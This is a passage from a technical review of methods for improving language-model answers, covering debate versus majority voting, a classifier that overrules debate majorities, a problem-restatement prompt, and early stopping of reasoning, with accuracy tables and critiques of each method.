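|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by about two points. But the vote used five answers from an untrained model, while the debate used 30 (ten candidates, then four rounds of five) from a trained one. A vote among 30 answers from the trained model would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also tested training that rewarded right answers without rewarding good confidence. When debate started from varied answers, this training gave averages of 74.0% and 70.0%, so the confidence signal seems to have added one or two points. With varied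 answers alone, debate scored below the vote for both models on the broadest test of general knowledge.

### Overruling the majority

Another option is to decide after the debate whether to accept the majority's answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. Accepting the dissenter's answer on only those 175 questions would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

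The method uses a set of decision trees trained on 22 features of the debate. These include how often members endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter kept its position, and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. The trees estimate the chance that the dissenter is right, and the system overrules the majority only when that chance is high.

| Who decides | Majorities rightly overruled | Majorities wrongly overruled | Change in accuracy (points) |
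|---|---|---|---|
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

GPT-4o rescued more correct minority answers than the decision trees did, but it also overruled many more correct majorities. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that it shares with the debaters. The trees did well by being cautious, but they left 136 of the 175 correct dissenters outvoted. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, an instruction that made GPT-4o's copies more independent had a similar drawback, since it suppressed good and bad changes alike.

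The gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests using the same questions on which they measured the gain. With the best single threshold for all six, the gain was 1.08 points. The method needs debates with known answers for training, and it cannot correct a unanimous mistake. It did far better in school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were right, than on science and technology questions, where 7 of 23 were wrong.

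### Restating the problem

Self-Thought, a method from Wan and colleagues, directs a model's attention back to the question, whereas a request to find errors directs it to the old answer. The model first lists the key facts and constraints, describes the general type of problem, and sets out the inputs as if for a computer program, without solving the problem. It then answers again with this restatement in its context.

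In one example, Jen picks four numbers from ten in a lottery. She wins a prize if at least two of them match the four numbers drawn, and the grand prize if all four match. The task is to find her chance of winning the grand prize, given that she has won a prize. GPT-4o-mini first counted 6 ways to match two numbers, 4 ways to match three and 1 way to match all four, which gave 1/11. These counts left out the different ways to draw the non-matching numbers. After restating the problem, the model included them by multiplying the 6 by 15 and the 4 by 6, and reached the correct answer, 1/115.

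| Average accuracy on five tests (%) | First answer | After Self-Refine | After Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

These are large gains for a change of prompt, but they depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o-mini went from 55% to 100% at sorting words and from 39% to 88% on the Game of 24. Some of the Game of 24 gain may come from correcting the format of answers. In one example, the model first answered "24" instead of giving a calculation, and the first revision fixed only that. The two competition mathematics tests had 30 problems each, so a 10-point gain on either means three more correct answers.

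A plain summary of the problem worked much less well, with 27% on the Game of 24, so the detailed restatement seems to matter. But every variant Wan and colleagues tested started from an existing answer. A model that restated the problem before its first attempt might do just as well without revision, as Kamoi's objection to earlier successes would suggest. Self-Thought also takes two more calls per round. Wan and colleagues compared it with a vote by matching the number of votes to the number of rounds, so their method used about twice as many calls.

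Other changes to the wording of the prompt have helped less. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write or find new test questions that met certain rules, and could try again after failing. Asking the model to explain its failure gave the largest average gain, but in six of eight models its advantage over other wordings was not significant. Simply asking the model to retry worked about as well as asking it for instructions or keywords to guide its next attempt. Second attempts passed more often overall, but 85% of the attempts that the researchers classified repeated the earlier kind of failure.

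### When to stop

A revision request that improves accuracy at first can reduce it when repeated. With Self-Thought, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at sorting words rose from 13.8% to 66.3% in the first round, then fell in every later round, to 35.0% after the fifth.

Liu and Meng's stopping rule would have worked here. In the first round, the model corrected 67% of its wrong answers and spoiled 36% of its right ones, which puts the limit r / (r + h) at about 65%. Accuracy was already just above that, so revision should have stopped under the rule. However, the rule wrongly assumes that these rates stay constant, which would have kept accuracy near 65% in later rounds. It also requires a sample of questions with known answers, as does Zhang's gate for choosing which answers to revise.

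The main reason to stop reasoning models early is to save compute. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. But that point is hard to identify while a model is still reasoning, because it may yet change its answer.

Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise possible answers while Qwen3-8B was still reasoning, and used it to stop Qwen at the first one. This cut token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that read the question and let Qwen continue to its third possible answer if it predicted that reflection was likely to help. With both models, Qwen used 24.5% fewer tokens than it did without early stopping, and its accuracy was 81.8%, so stopping early still prevented more good corrections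 than harmful changes.

The loss was largest on one of the hardest tests, at 5.0 points, and smallest on the easiest, at 1.4 points. *When More Thinking Hurts* similarly found that the best token limit varied 7.5-fold with the difficulty of the problem. A single limit would therefore cut off useful work on hard problems or allow needless second-guessing on easy ones.
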